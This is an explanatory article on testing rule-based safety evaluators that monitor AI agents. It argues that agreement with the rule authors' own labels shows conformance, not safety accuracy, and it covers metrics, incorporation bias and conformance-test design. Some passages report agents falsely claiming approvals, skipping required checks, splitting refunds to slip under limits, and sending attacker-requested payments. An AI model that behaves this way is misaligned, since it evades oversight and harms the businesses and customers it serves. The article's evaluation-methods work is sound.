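# Conformance and accuracy in rule-based safety evaluators: what agreement with the rule authors' own labels shows, and how to measure the rest

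## What does a rule-based safety evaluator do, and what can its score be compared with?

A rule-based safety evaluator is a program that applies fixed, written rules to a record of an AI system's behaviour and returns a verdict such as "unsafe" or "safe". Developers build many of these programs for agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things such as look up a customer, change a booking or send a payment. Because the evaluator is ordinary code, the same record always produces the same verdict, and a reviewer can trace that verdict to the rule behind it. The main alternative is a second language model that assesses the record. It handles unusual phrasing better, but it requires a model call each time and its verdict on the same record can vary.

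The people who write the rules often also write the test cases and the correct answer for each, then report that the evaluator matched all or nearly all of those answers. How much this result shows about safety depends on what goes into the evaluator's verdicts and what they are compared with.

### What the evaluator reads

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds and an evaluator to flag any refund above 500 dollars that has no recorded approval. The evaluator's input is an episode, which is a complete record of one run of the agent, including the inputs, the actions and their results. For a 700-dollar refund, the episode would include the call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount, the approval status in the shop's database at that moment, and the text of the conversation with the customer.

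The arguments include the amount but not the approval, so the evaluator has to get the approval from the state of the system. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes code of this sort for an airline agent. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but the call that cancels a reservation includes only the reservation number, so the code gets the booking time through a read-only lookup.

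Text is a difficult source for rules to use because an agent may write that a manager has approved a refund when no manager has. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into rules for agents, therefore accepts as facts only fields from real tool results and what the user says, never the agent's own claims. Rules that match wording can also mark faithful answers as failures. The rule classifier in *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-use failures, can do this when the agent uses the correct value but does not copy the exact string that the rule expects.

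### From record to verdict

A rule in NOMOS has five parts: an identifier, a type, the set of tools it covers, a condition that code can test, and the policy sentence it came from. The type is either "forbidden" (block the call while the condition holds) or "precondition" (block the call until the condition holds). One function takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current facts, and returns either "allow" or "block" plus the rule responsible. Reduced to its logic, the refund rule reads:

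> Flag the call if it uses the refund tool, the amount is above 500, and no approval for this refund is on record.

One flagged call makes the whole episode "unsafe".

The choice of rule type determines what happens when information is missing. If the approvals database is down, a precondition ("an approval must be on record") flags every large refund until the database comes back. A prohibition ("no refund that a manager has refused") lets the same refunds through, because the evaluator finds no refusal on record either. For this reason, Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

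Evaluators with several rules also need a way to combine them. According to *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the open-source policy language Cedar denies requests by default and allows one only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Some rules apply to sequences of calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) includes rules against sequences such as reading sensitive local data and then opening a network connection, where each step alone might be acceptable.

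### Scoring a log and stopping an action

An evaluator that runs on a log after the fact can only score what the agent did. The 700-dollar refund has already gone out, and the verdict goes into a report. A gate is an evaluator whose verdict takes effect while the agent runs. When the agent requests the refund, the rule flags it and the shop's system refuses the payment.

According to AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, its policy engine has two modes. In LOG_ONLY mode, it evaluates each action and records whether it would have allowed that action. In ENFORCE mode, it allows or denies the action. AWS also lets developers set the mode for each policy separately, and advises them to move a policy to enforcement "once you trust the results". Conversely, Rabinovich and colleagues took a method for generating code that blocks tool calls and used the code only to score finished conversations.

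The same rule can return the same verdict in either mode, but a false alarm does much more harm at a gate, where it leaves a customer without a refund, than in a log, where it takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

### Two hundred matches, and what they match

Suppose the refund rule's authors write 200 test cases. Each describes an episode (700 dollars without approval, 700 dollars with approval, 40 dollars without) and is labeled with the verdict they expect. They run the evaluator, and it matches all 200 labels. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* includes a small example of this procedure. The tutorial's rule permits refunds under 1,000 dollars, and it is followed by two test calls, one for 500 dollars with the note "should be allowed" and one for 2,000 dollars with the note "should be denied".

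A verdict can be compared with the rule as written, the answer the rule's authors expect, or whether the refund harmed a customer or the firm. People confuse these three comparisons because they often give the same result.

Checking code against the written rule can reveal simple mistakes. In an example policy from AWS, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below $500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500. Another way to look for implementation errors is to code the rules twice and compare the results. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports that a second, independent implementation of eight rules agreed with the first on all 5,120 possible inputs. Testing every input was feasible because each consisted of one of ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes. However, 476 of the inputs fell under no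 rule, and the paper does not claim that the resulting labels agree with human judgment.

The rule authors' expected answer can differ from the rule's wording when they had something in mind that they did not write down. For example, they may expect two 300-dollar refunds for one order to be flagged because they were thinking of the total, while the rule tests each refund separately. The 200 matches show that no such difference appeared in those cases. This property is called conformance, meaning that the code returns what the rule authors understand their rules to require. Ravindran and Deochake got the same kind of result when their evaluator correctly classified all 20 scenarios, which they describe as "co-designed with the policy rules". Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, calls his own version "implementation conformance testing", which is a good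 name for all tests of this kind.

Breaking a rule does not always cause harm. An agent that pays a customer 700 dollars without approval has broken the rule, but it has harmed nobody if the shop owed the customer that money. Rabinovich and colleagues counted similar cases in a simulated airline. Across six models, between 8% and 17% of the runs that changed a booking or other record ended in the correct final state even though the agent had skipped a check that the policy required. Typically, the customer had told the truth and the agent had not verified it. Whether such a run is unsafe is debatable, since skipping the same check would let a dishonest customer get a change they were not entitled to.

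The opposite case, harm without a violation, is worse for the evaluator. A shop that refunds 450 dollars to a fraudster loses the money, but the refund violates no rule. On a simulated bank under attack, the gate of Yu and colleagues refused every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attack runs, however, the agent sent a payment the attacker had requested to a payee already in the account's history instead, which the policy permits.

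Safety accuracy is how well the evaluator's verdicts match whether the behaviour was actually unsafe, judged by a standard independent of the rules. The 200 matches do not measure this, because the same people wrote both the rules and the expected answers, using the same idea of danger.

### The measures, on one table

Measuring safety accuracy requires independent labels, which are judgments by people who did not write the rules and cannot see the evaluator's verdicts. In a hypothetical example, such people read 1,000 refund episodes and decide which were unsafe.

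| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Evaluator does not flag | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The basic measures are all ratios of cells in this table:

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all episodes that are unsafe | 40/1,000 = 4% |
| Flag rate | share of all episodes that the evaluator flags, rightly or wrongly | 90/1,000 = 9% |
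| Sensitivity | share of unsafe episodes that the evaluator flags | 30/40 = 75% |
| Specificity | share of safe episodes that the evaluator leaves unflagged | 900/960 ≈ 94% |
| Precision | share of flagged episodes that are unsafe | 30/90 ≈ 33% |

Two thirds of the flags are false alarms, even though the evaluator flags only about 6% of safe episodes, because safe episodes outnumber unsafe ones by 24 to 1. Precision measured on one population therefore does not carry over to another. In one of their tests, Ravindran and Deochake had their evaluator decide whether to admit 16 tools, half of them malicious. With the fullest evidence, it rejected 7 of the 8 malicious tools and 2 of the 8 benign ones, a precision of 78%. If only 4% of tools were malicious and it rejected the same shares of malicious and benign tools, precision would drop to about 13%.

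Raw agreement in the refund table is (30 + 900)/1,000, or 93%. That sounds good until one notices that an evaluator that never flagged anything would agree with the labels 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. It measures agreement between two labellers beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. We can treat the evaluator as one of the labellers. It flags 9% of episodes and the people label 4% unsafe, so p_e = 0.09 × 0.04 + 0.91 × 0.96, or about 0.877. Then κ = (0.93 − 0.877)/(1 − 0.877), or about 0.43, compared with exactly zero for the evaluator that never flags an episode.

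Kappa treats the two labellers alike, so it can be high even when both are wrong. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports kappa between one human reviewer and a benchmark's existing labels on a sample of 100 episodes, and warns that the scores do not estimate label accuracy. Kappa also depends on prevalence. If prevalence rose from 4% to 40% while the refund evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, κ would rise from 0.43 to about 0.71. *ToolFailBench* reports mean kappas of 0.649 and 0.664 between its rule classifier and two language-model judges, and attributes the lower values on rare labels mainly to their rarity.

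The people who wrote the refund rule could fill in the same table from their 200 cases. Both error cells would hold zero, and sensitivity, specificity, precision and κ would all equal 1. The arithmetic would be correct, but the column headings would have to change to "authors expect a flag" and "authors expect no flag".

### Verification, validation and two open questions

Software engineers describe this difference as one between verification, which is checking whether developers built a product to its specification, and validation, which is checking whether the specification is right for the purpose. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm put the two as questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" Some people use the words interchangeably, so it is worth checking which process a test report describes.

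The 200 matches are a verification result. Validating the refund rule would mean asking whether 500 dollars is a sensible threshold, whether a recorded approval shows that anyone looked at the claim, and whether split payments should count together.

The choice of specification also matters. Yu and colleagues' compiler turned the telecom policy sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time a company has reason to send one. Code that correctly enforced this rule would match every test case derived from it, but would do the opposite of what the policy intended. The researchers found the error by running the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that the agent had completed successfully.

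Even if the refund rule passes on every count, the shop still does not know how often unsafe refunds occur. The authors decided how many of the 200 cases would be violations, so the proportion of violations gives no information about the shop's customers. The flag rate on live traffic does describe them, but it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. In the invented table, it is 9%, more than twice the true prevalence.

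The shop also doesn't know what effect the gate would have, meaning the difference in harm, and in useful work lost, between running the system with the gate and without it. After the gate refuses a 700-dollar refund, the agent may ask a manager for approval, send two payments of 350 dollars, or turn the customer away. The expected verdict on the original call is "unsafe" whichever of these the agent does. Yu and colleagues measured a gate's effect on their simulated bank by running the agent with and without it. With the gate, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. The agent's success on ordinary tasks, with no attack under way, fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this second drop could be noise.

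## Why does agreement with the rule authors' own labels not measure safety accuracy?

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer 300 dollars twice on one order, although the shop owed nothing. The rule's authors labelled this case "safe" because each payment is under the limit. The evaluator also returns "safe", so it is scored as correct even though it missed the harm. A score against the authors' labels is only as informative about harm as the labels are. We can state this exactly using elementary probability.

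### Three answers for one refund

Every episode has three yes-or-no answers: E, the evaluator's verdict; L, the co-authored label, which the people who wrote the rules gave the case; and H, whether the refund did harm. The reported figure is a = P(E = L), the share of cases on which the evaluator matches the label. The share on which the label is right about harm is b = P(L = H). Safety accuracy is P(E = H).

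Since each answer has only two possible values, E can equal H in two ways. Either the evaluator matches a correct label, or it departs from a wrong one and the two errors cancel. Let x be the share of cases in which they cancel. The evaluator departs from the label, or the label is wrong, or both, in (1 − a) + (1 − b) − x of the cases. In the remaining a + b − 1 + x, the evaluator matches a correct label. Adding the two ways together gives

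P(E = H) = (a + b − 1 + x) + x = a + b − 1 + 2x.

Comparing E with L does not reveal x, but x has limits. It cannot be larger than 1 − a or 1 − b. It also cannot be smaller than zero, or smaller than 1 − a − b, because two kinds of error that together add up to more than 100% of the cases have to overlap. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|a + b − 1| ≤ P(E = H) ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

If the evaluator matches 90% of the labels and 90% of the labels are right, its accuracy is between 80% and 100%. It is 100% if the evaluator disagrees with exactly the labels that are wrong, and 80% if it disagrees only with labels that are right.

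When a = 1, there are no departures, x is zero, and both limits equal b. An evaluator that agrees perfectly with its authors is exactly as accurate as they are. The test never measured b, and the same 200 matches would have appeared whether b was 99% or 60%. (Developers who treat their own reading of the written policy as the standard set b to 1 by definition, and their score is then about compliance, not harm.)

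Raising agreement can therefore lower accuracy. In the 90% example, if developers edited an evaluator that was right about every case until it matched every label, its accuracy would fall to 90%.

### The 200 cases, labelled again

The refund rule's authors labelled 80 of their 200 cases unsafe and 120 safe. Suppose that outside reviewers, who know how each refund turned out and are always right, check the same cases. They find that 10 of the 80 "unsafe" refunds were harmless, because the shop owed the money and only the paperwork was missing. They also find that 20 of the 120 "safe" refunds were harmful. In some, the agent had split a large refund into payments under 500 dollars. In others, the recorded approval came from someone with no authority to give it.

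| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe and flagged | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Labelled safe and not flagged | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Agreement with the authors' labels is still 100%. Accuracy is (70 + 100)/200, or 85%, which is the value of b. Sensitivity is 70/90, or about 78%, and specificity is 100/110, or about 91%. The authors' original report would have looked the same if they had made no mistakes.

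Even the corrected figures describe the authors' test cases, not the shop's traffic. The authors wrote many violations, so 45% of the test refunds are harmful. The 88% precision would not hold for traffic where harm is rarer.

There is also little reason to expect sensitivity to stay the same in real traffic. The evaluator caught all 70 harmful refunds of the kinds its authors had anticipated and none of the 20 others, so its sensitivity of 78% is the share of harm in the test set that they had anticipated. If the unanticipated kinds, split refunds and improper approvals, made up 60% of the harm in real traffic, sensitivity there would be 40%.

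### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing the test (the index test) with a reference standard, the best available way of deciding who has the condition. If the index test's result forms part of the reference standard, the comparison has incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study on whether a hand X-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray when they decided whether to operate. The study therefore partly compares the X-ray with itself, which inflates the X-ray's measured accuracy.

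The same review found this bias in three studies of how well police officers recognise drug impairment. In all three, one field sobriety test was both the test being evaluated and the reference standard for impairment, and none considered how often that test wrongly finds a sober person impaired.

According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity. It often arises when the reference standard is a clinician's judgment, because the clinician has often used the test being evaluated to reach that judgment. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies in traditional Chinese medicine in which the tongue's appearance was, or may have been, part of the definition of the diagnosis. It concluded that this inflated accuracy by an unknown amount and that no adjustment in a meta-analysis could restore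 the missing independence between the test and the diagnosis.

Software evaluations can have the same defect. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested language models that work out what the columns in medical datasets mean. They prepared the reference labels before running any model, then expanded the labels with code that applied fixed rules. A rule-based program matched 95% of these labels, compared with 87% for the best language-model setup. Because the program and the labels had a common origin, the researchers call the program's lead "partly definitional" and say that agreement with the labels means consistency, not correctness.

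Requiring some evidence from outside the tool partly addresses this problem. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) scores a tool that checks industrial control code for errors, and the same tool helped establish some of the "safe" labels by consensus. The benchmark's developers required every such label to have at least one basis independent of the tool, and only 18 of their 83 program variants rely on consensus at all.

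### How the evaluator and the labels come to share errors

If the refund rule's authors wrote their labels by hand before running the evaluator, none of its verdicts could have entered the answer key. This would rule out incorporation in the strict sense, but it would not make the errors in the labels independent of the errors in the rules.

The most obvious reason is that the rule authors use the same idea of harm to write the rule and to label cases. They think of an unsafe refund as a large, unapproved one, and they write that into the rule. They then label a 450-dollar refund to a fraudster as safe for the same reason that it passes the rule. Other people's labels would help, because other people may have a different idea of what can go wrong.

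Having other people label the cases does not correct for cases the author left out. An author who has never thought of split refunds will not write a case with two payments on one order, and an outside reviewer cannot check a case that is not in the set. The reviewer might agree with all 200 labels, so that b = 1 on the test cases, while b is much lower on real traffic. Writing 2,000 cases from the same list of worries would not fix this. Wang (2026) presents *Matoi*, a system for authorising agents' actions, describes its results on authored tests as "conformance counts", and warns that matching a local answer key is not evidence of semantic generalisation. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge a similar limit in their co-designed scenarios. They describe their rules as an executable specification of the policy, not a proof that the policy is complete, and call for independently authored scenarios.

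A third source of shared error is the record. Suppose the log for a refund contains "approved: yes" but not the approver's name. The evaluator passes the refund, and so does a careful outside reviewer who reads the same log. Wang points out that a signature shows who issued an approval, but not whether that person's judgment was correct.

Dentistry has a well-documented version of this problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI models that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference label was either a person's reading of the same image the model received or something the reviewers could not determine. They found no case in which a model's output had influenced the human label, which would have been classical incorporation bias. But when the person and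 the model have only the same image, both miss whatever it does not show. Hiding the model's output from the person does not fix this, because only a reference based on information the model did not have can reveal such errors.

The effect could be large. In cadavers, where tissue samples show the true state of the bone, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary consider a model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity when measured against such readers. If the model's output depends on disease only through the readers' labels, it detects 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%, of the actual disease. They present this as a scenario, not a correction, because a real model might find some of what readers miss. They also cite two evaluations of one commercial product family, which had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people reading the same X-rays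 and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans read by blinded specialists, although the two studies also differed in size and patients.

The last route is revision. The refund rule's authors run their 200 cases, find six mismatches, settle each by changing either the rule or the label, and run the cases again. Each change might be an improvement, but a process that stops only when there are no mismatches will end at 100% agreement whatever the quality of the rule. A similar problem occurs in medicine. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 accuracy studies of a blood test for infection in newborns and found that in 16 of them, researchers had chosen the cut-off values after seeing the results, which makes other studies less likely to reproduce those results.

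Revision can also affect outside labels. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, six human raters annotated 200 prompts to check the attributes that a language model had assigned. The developers had already used this panel while building the system, so the paper does not count it as an untouched test set. Training the labellers can have a similar effect. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether AI assistants notice urgent danger, and it used a human annotator to audit labels from an AI judge. The agreed answers in the annotator's calibration exercise were identical to the judge's own labels, and the paper concludes that the exercise shows fit to the rubric but provides no independent check.

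### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Separate work is not enough to prevent shared errors. An experiment from the 1980s tested this on programmers. At the time, some engineers proposed making software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions side by side and accepting the majority's output. They called this N-version programming, and its expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently. Some advocates also wanted to test software by running two versions on a very large number of cases and assuming that the output was correct wherever the two agreed, without anyone working out the right answer. Rule authors make much the same assumption when they count matches between their code and their own labels.

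In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and had already rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on one million more random cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold program's.

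The programs were very good individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply about 127 cases of two or more programs failing together. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Separating the students geographically had not prevented shared faults either, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

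Some of these faults were in the check for whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry and not to the specification. A tester who forgot the same thing would not have written a test for it. Knight and Leveson argue more generally, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, people who construct test data are likely to make them too.

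Critics of Knight and Leveson, mainly Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had not tested their own programs for independence, and that a NASA-led group had tested 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion.

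Two studies found the same pattern in code written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to coding agents from several companies. Among the 48 resulting programs that passed the entry test, two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. A developer who has one model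 write the rules and another write the test answers should therefore expect them to share some mistakes.

Redundancy was still useful in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The 1986 paper claimed only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

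The situation is worse for a safety evaluator than in these experiments in two respects. Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, whereas the refund rule's authors wrote both the rule and the labels. The experiments also took the specification as given. If it had described the wrong conditions for launching an interceptor, all 27 programs and the gold program could have agreed on every case and been wrong. Zhu (2026) acknowledges this limit in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, a test of how messages between AI agents affect their compliance with policies. A separately written evaluator produced no mismatches on 1,200 reference cases, which Zhu describes as "implementation consistency against the same authored specifications", not as confirmation that the specifications mean what they should.

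### "But the authors are the experts"

The rule authors may know more about refund fraud than anyone else in the company. They have read the complaints and talked to the finance department, and an outsider with an afternoon's training may well label the cases less accurately. On this view, the rule authors' labels are good evidence of which cases are harmful, so an evaluator's agreement with those labels is good evidence of its accuracy.

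This is a reasonable argument for expecting b to be high, but it does not measure b. The 200 matches don't measure it either, because they compare the experts' rule with the same experts' labels. Expertise also gives limited protection against making the same errors as others. In the 1986 experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs shared.

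To support the claim that their labels are correct, rule authors need other qualified people to label the cases without seeing the authors' answers. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience reached final labels identical to the reference answers. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), however, the outside consensus matched only 78.9% of the authors' labels, and the paper does not count agreement within its own author team as evidence of reliability.

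But excluding the authors' knowledge altogether may lead to wrong labels. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, describes a similar dilemma for its expert panel. If the panel sees the scans under study, their accuracy may appear falsely high, but without them the panel may misdiagnose some patients. The refund rule's authors can explain how approvals work without revealing how they labelled each case.

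### "A perfect score must count for something"

Agreement with the rule authors' labels does count as evidence against coding errors. If a bug affected 2% of cases of the kind the authors write, the probability that 200 randomly chosen cases of that kind would all miss it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so 200 matches make such a bug unlikely.

A perfect score can also show that the evaluator has the information it needs to apply its rules. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) tested AI models on company approval decisions such as procurement and compliance reviews. Its control was an ordinary program that read the same case files and ran the published policy functions. The program succeeded on all 1,700 decisions, while the three language models succeeded on between 74% and 95%. According to the paper, the perfect score means the prepared facts and policy were enough to produce the expected answers.

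The score is evidence that the rules are right only if it would be less likely with wrong rules. In the relabelled refund example, the rule is wrong about 30 of the 200 cases, and the authors made the same 30 mistakes in their labels. As long as the code has no bugs, the probability of 200 matches is 100%. It would also be 100% if the rule and the labels were both right, so the score gives no reason to think the rule is right rather than wrong.

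That example assumes that the authors notice nothing while labelling, which may be too pessimistic, because writing out a specific case can reveal a problem they missed when writing the rule. Suppose that, if the rule were wrong, the authors would have a one-in-five chance of noticing and writing at least one label that contradicted it. A perfect score on the first run would then have an 80% probability if the rule were wrong and 100% if it were right. Someone who began with even odds that the rule was right should raise that probability to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. If the authors kept revising until everything matched, the final score would not justify even that small increase, although the mismatches from the first run could be very informative.

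The calculation is different with independent labels. If reviewers who knew the true outcomes labelled 200 cases drawn at random, an evaluator that is right about 85% of cases would match all 200 labels with probability 0.85²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a hundred trillion.

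## What does a conformance test establish, and how is a strong one built?

Suppose a programmer writes the refund rule so that it compares amounts as text, the way a dictionary orders words. "700" comes after "500", so the evaluator flags an unapproved refund of 700 dollars. "40" comes before "500", so a 40-dollar refund passes. But "1200" also comes before "500", because 1 comes before 5, so the evaluator wrongly passes an unapproved refund of 1,200 dollars. It would still return the expected verdict on three typical cases from the rule authors' test set: 700 dollars without approval, 700 dollars with approval, and 40 dollars without approval.

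A good conformance test catches this kind of mistake. It can also find rules that never apply, rules that contradict each other, and verdicts that change by accident when someone edits the code. It should come before any measurement of safety accuracy, because the faulty program's accuracy would depend on the first digits of the refunds in the sample. Nobody could explain that figure from the rule or expect it to hold next month. An evaluator that fails its conformance test is not ready for use, however accurate it looked on a set of episodes.

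### One case for each condition

The refund rule flags a call when three conditions hold together. Four cases are enough to check that the code uses all three:

| Case | Refund tool? | Above 500? | No approval for this refund? | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700-dollar refund, no approval | yes | yes | yes | flag |
| 700-dollar store credit, no approval | no | yes | yes | no flag |
| 40-dollar refund, no approval | yes | no | yes | no flag |
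| 700-dollar refund, approved | yes | yes | no | no flag |

Each of the last three rows changes one condition, so that row fails if the code ignores the condition. A fifth case, 700 dollars with an approval for a different refund, tests the words "for this refund".

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) isolates conditions in the same way. Its evaluator requires an agent to file a structured claim about each tool call, including what the call will do and the maximum amount involved. The evaluator compares the claim with the call and with facts the server holds, such as what the user asked for. In one kind of test case, the claim matches the call exactly but both go beyond the user's request, so only the check against the request can reject the call.

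An evaluator that never flags anything would pass three of the four cases in the table, so a report should show which cases passed, not just how many. Wang faced a related problem when testing Matoi on scripted transfers in a simulated bank. Some of the benchmark's success conditions already held before any transfer took place, so Wang reported those separately from completed work.

### Cases on either side of the threshold

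If the evaluator flags an unapproved refund of $700 and passes one of $40, its limit could be almost anywhere between the two. Testing unapproved refunds of $500.00, which should pass, and $500.01, which should be flagged, checks the limit to the cent. A test at the exact limit would also have caught the mistake in the AWS example policy.

These tests miss the text-comparison fault, since "500.01" also comes after "500.00" as text. Metamorphic testing can catch it without an answer key. The tester specifies how two verdicts should be related, rather than the right verdict for each case. For example, raising the amount of a refund should never remove a flag, and neither should deleting its approval. The faulty program fails this test because raising a refund from 700 to 1,200 dollars removes the flag.

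Zhu and Wang ran 232 metamorphic tests. Of these, 136 required the full evaluator to be at least as strict as a version with fewer checks. The other 96 required that adding a serious contradiction to an acceptable case not lead to approval or a more lenient verdict. All 232 passed. These tests must be used alongside ordinary cases, because an evaluator that never flags a refund would satisfy both relations stated for the refund rule.

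### Deliberately broken inputs

In practice, the refund amount may be missing, negative or in another currency, or the approvals database may not respond. The refund rule does not cover most of these situations, so its authors have to choose a verdict before they can write the test. These cases are among the more useful ones to test because they expose gaps in the specification as well as bugs.

When a fact the evaluator needs is unavailable, one reasonable choice is to return a third verdict that sends the call to a person for review. Zhu and Wang's evaluator does this by treating the comparison as "unknown". They also checked that a malformed claim could not weaken a denial. When the server's policy denied an action, the evaluator still denied it in all eight cases with a well-formed claim and all eight with a malformed one. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar convention in *Testing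 Agentic Service Systems*, where "unknown" never counts as a pass.

A lost confirmation is a harder case. If the refund tool times out, the refund may have gone through even though the agent received no confirmation. Wang requires the system to look up the original refund before considering another one, to avoid paying twice.

Testers can also damage valid inputs on purpose. Madatha built a control system for coding agents, which are AI systems that read and write software, and started from 237 agent definitions, the files that tell each agent what to do and which tools it may use. All 237 compiled without errors into the formats of seven programming tools. Madatha then created violations in three ways:

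- changing a file's content after the system had recorded its checksum, a short code computed from the content (10 cases)
- giving low-privilege agents tools that their level did not allow (15 cases)
- writing commands and file paths that matched the system's list of blocked patterns (20 cases)

The system caught all 45. Madatha says this shows that "hand-written detectors match inputs constructed to be detected". This is especially true of the blocked commands, because he wrote them from the same patterns that the system looks for. The test does not cover differently worded commands that an attacker could use to achieve the same result.

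### Deliberately broken code

A test suite also needs testing. In mutation testing, programmers make copies of the evaluator, each with one deliberate fault, and run the full suite on every copy. If a copy passes every test, the suite would probably miss the same fault in the real evaluator.

| Deliberate fault | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| "above 500" becomes "500 or above" | exactly 500 dollars, no approval |
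| the approval check is missing | 700 dollars, approved |
| any approval in the database counts | 700 dollars, approval for another refund |
| amounts compared as text | 1,200 dollars, no approval |

Some surviving copies are harmless, so someone has to read each one. For example, if the shop records amounts in whole cents, "above 500.00" and "at least 500.01" give the same verdict on every refund, so no test can distinguish them.

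Zhu and Wang did a coarser version of this by removing whole groups of checks. Their full evaluator matched the expected verdict on all 136 authored scenarios. A version that compared the claim only with the call's tool, operation, target and amounts matched 55%. One that checked only the claim's format matched 32%, and one that accepted any written justification matched 15%. The falling scores show that the scenarios exercise the removed checks, but not how much protection those checks would give against real attacks, because Zhu and Wang derived the expected verdicts from the same profile of rules that the evaluator implements.

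*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a system that removes passwords and personal data from a shared screen before an AI assistant sees them. The complete system reached the expected outcome in all 11 test scenarios, while the redaction component alone reached it in 10. This difference does not show that the other components are necessary because, as Negi and Beshane point out, it follows from how they assigned the expected outcomes. The remaining scenario called for blocking a write to memory, which the redaction component does not do.

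### A second program, and every possible input

A second programmer can write the refund rule again from the same text without looking at the first program. Both programs then run on many refunds, and someone investigates every difference. If the second programmer compares amounts as numbers, the text-comparison fault shows up at the first unapproved refund of 1,200 dollars. But two programmers can make the same mistake, as the 1986 experiment with 27 programs showed.

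The second program can also be the faulty one. Negi and Beshane wrote a separate scoring program to decide whether a secret was still recoverable after redaction. They found an input containing a disguised password that the redactor correctly removed but the scorer could not recognise even in the unredacted text. They therefore call the scorer separately implemented, but not independent. To check that it worked at all, they tested whether it reported a secret the redactor had left intact and ignored harmless text.

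When the set of possible inputs is finite, a test can run both programs on every one. For refunds up to 10,000 dollars, counted in cents, the refund rule has about a million possible amounts, two possibilities for the tool and two for the approval. An ordinary computer can check the resulting combinations, about four million, quickly.

The two implementations of the eight rules in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* gave the same grade and named the same responsible rule for all 5,120 possible inputs. The rules grade an AI model's answer to a prompt, for example as "helpful compliance", "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". They use the prompt's topic and yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user asked for step-by-step instructions. The first implementation used a solver, a program that can prove whether any input satisfies a given set of conditions,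 and the second used plain yes-or-no logic.

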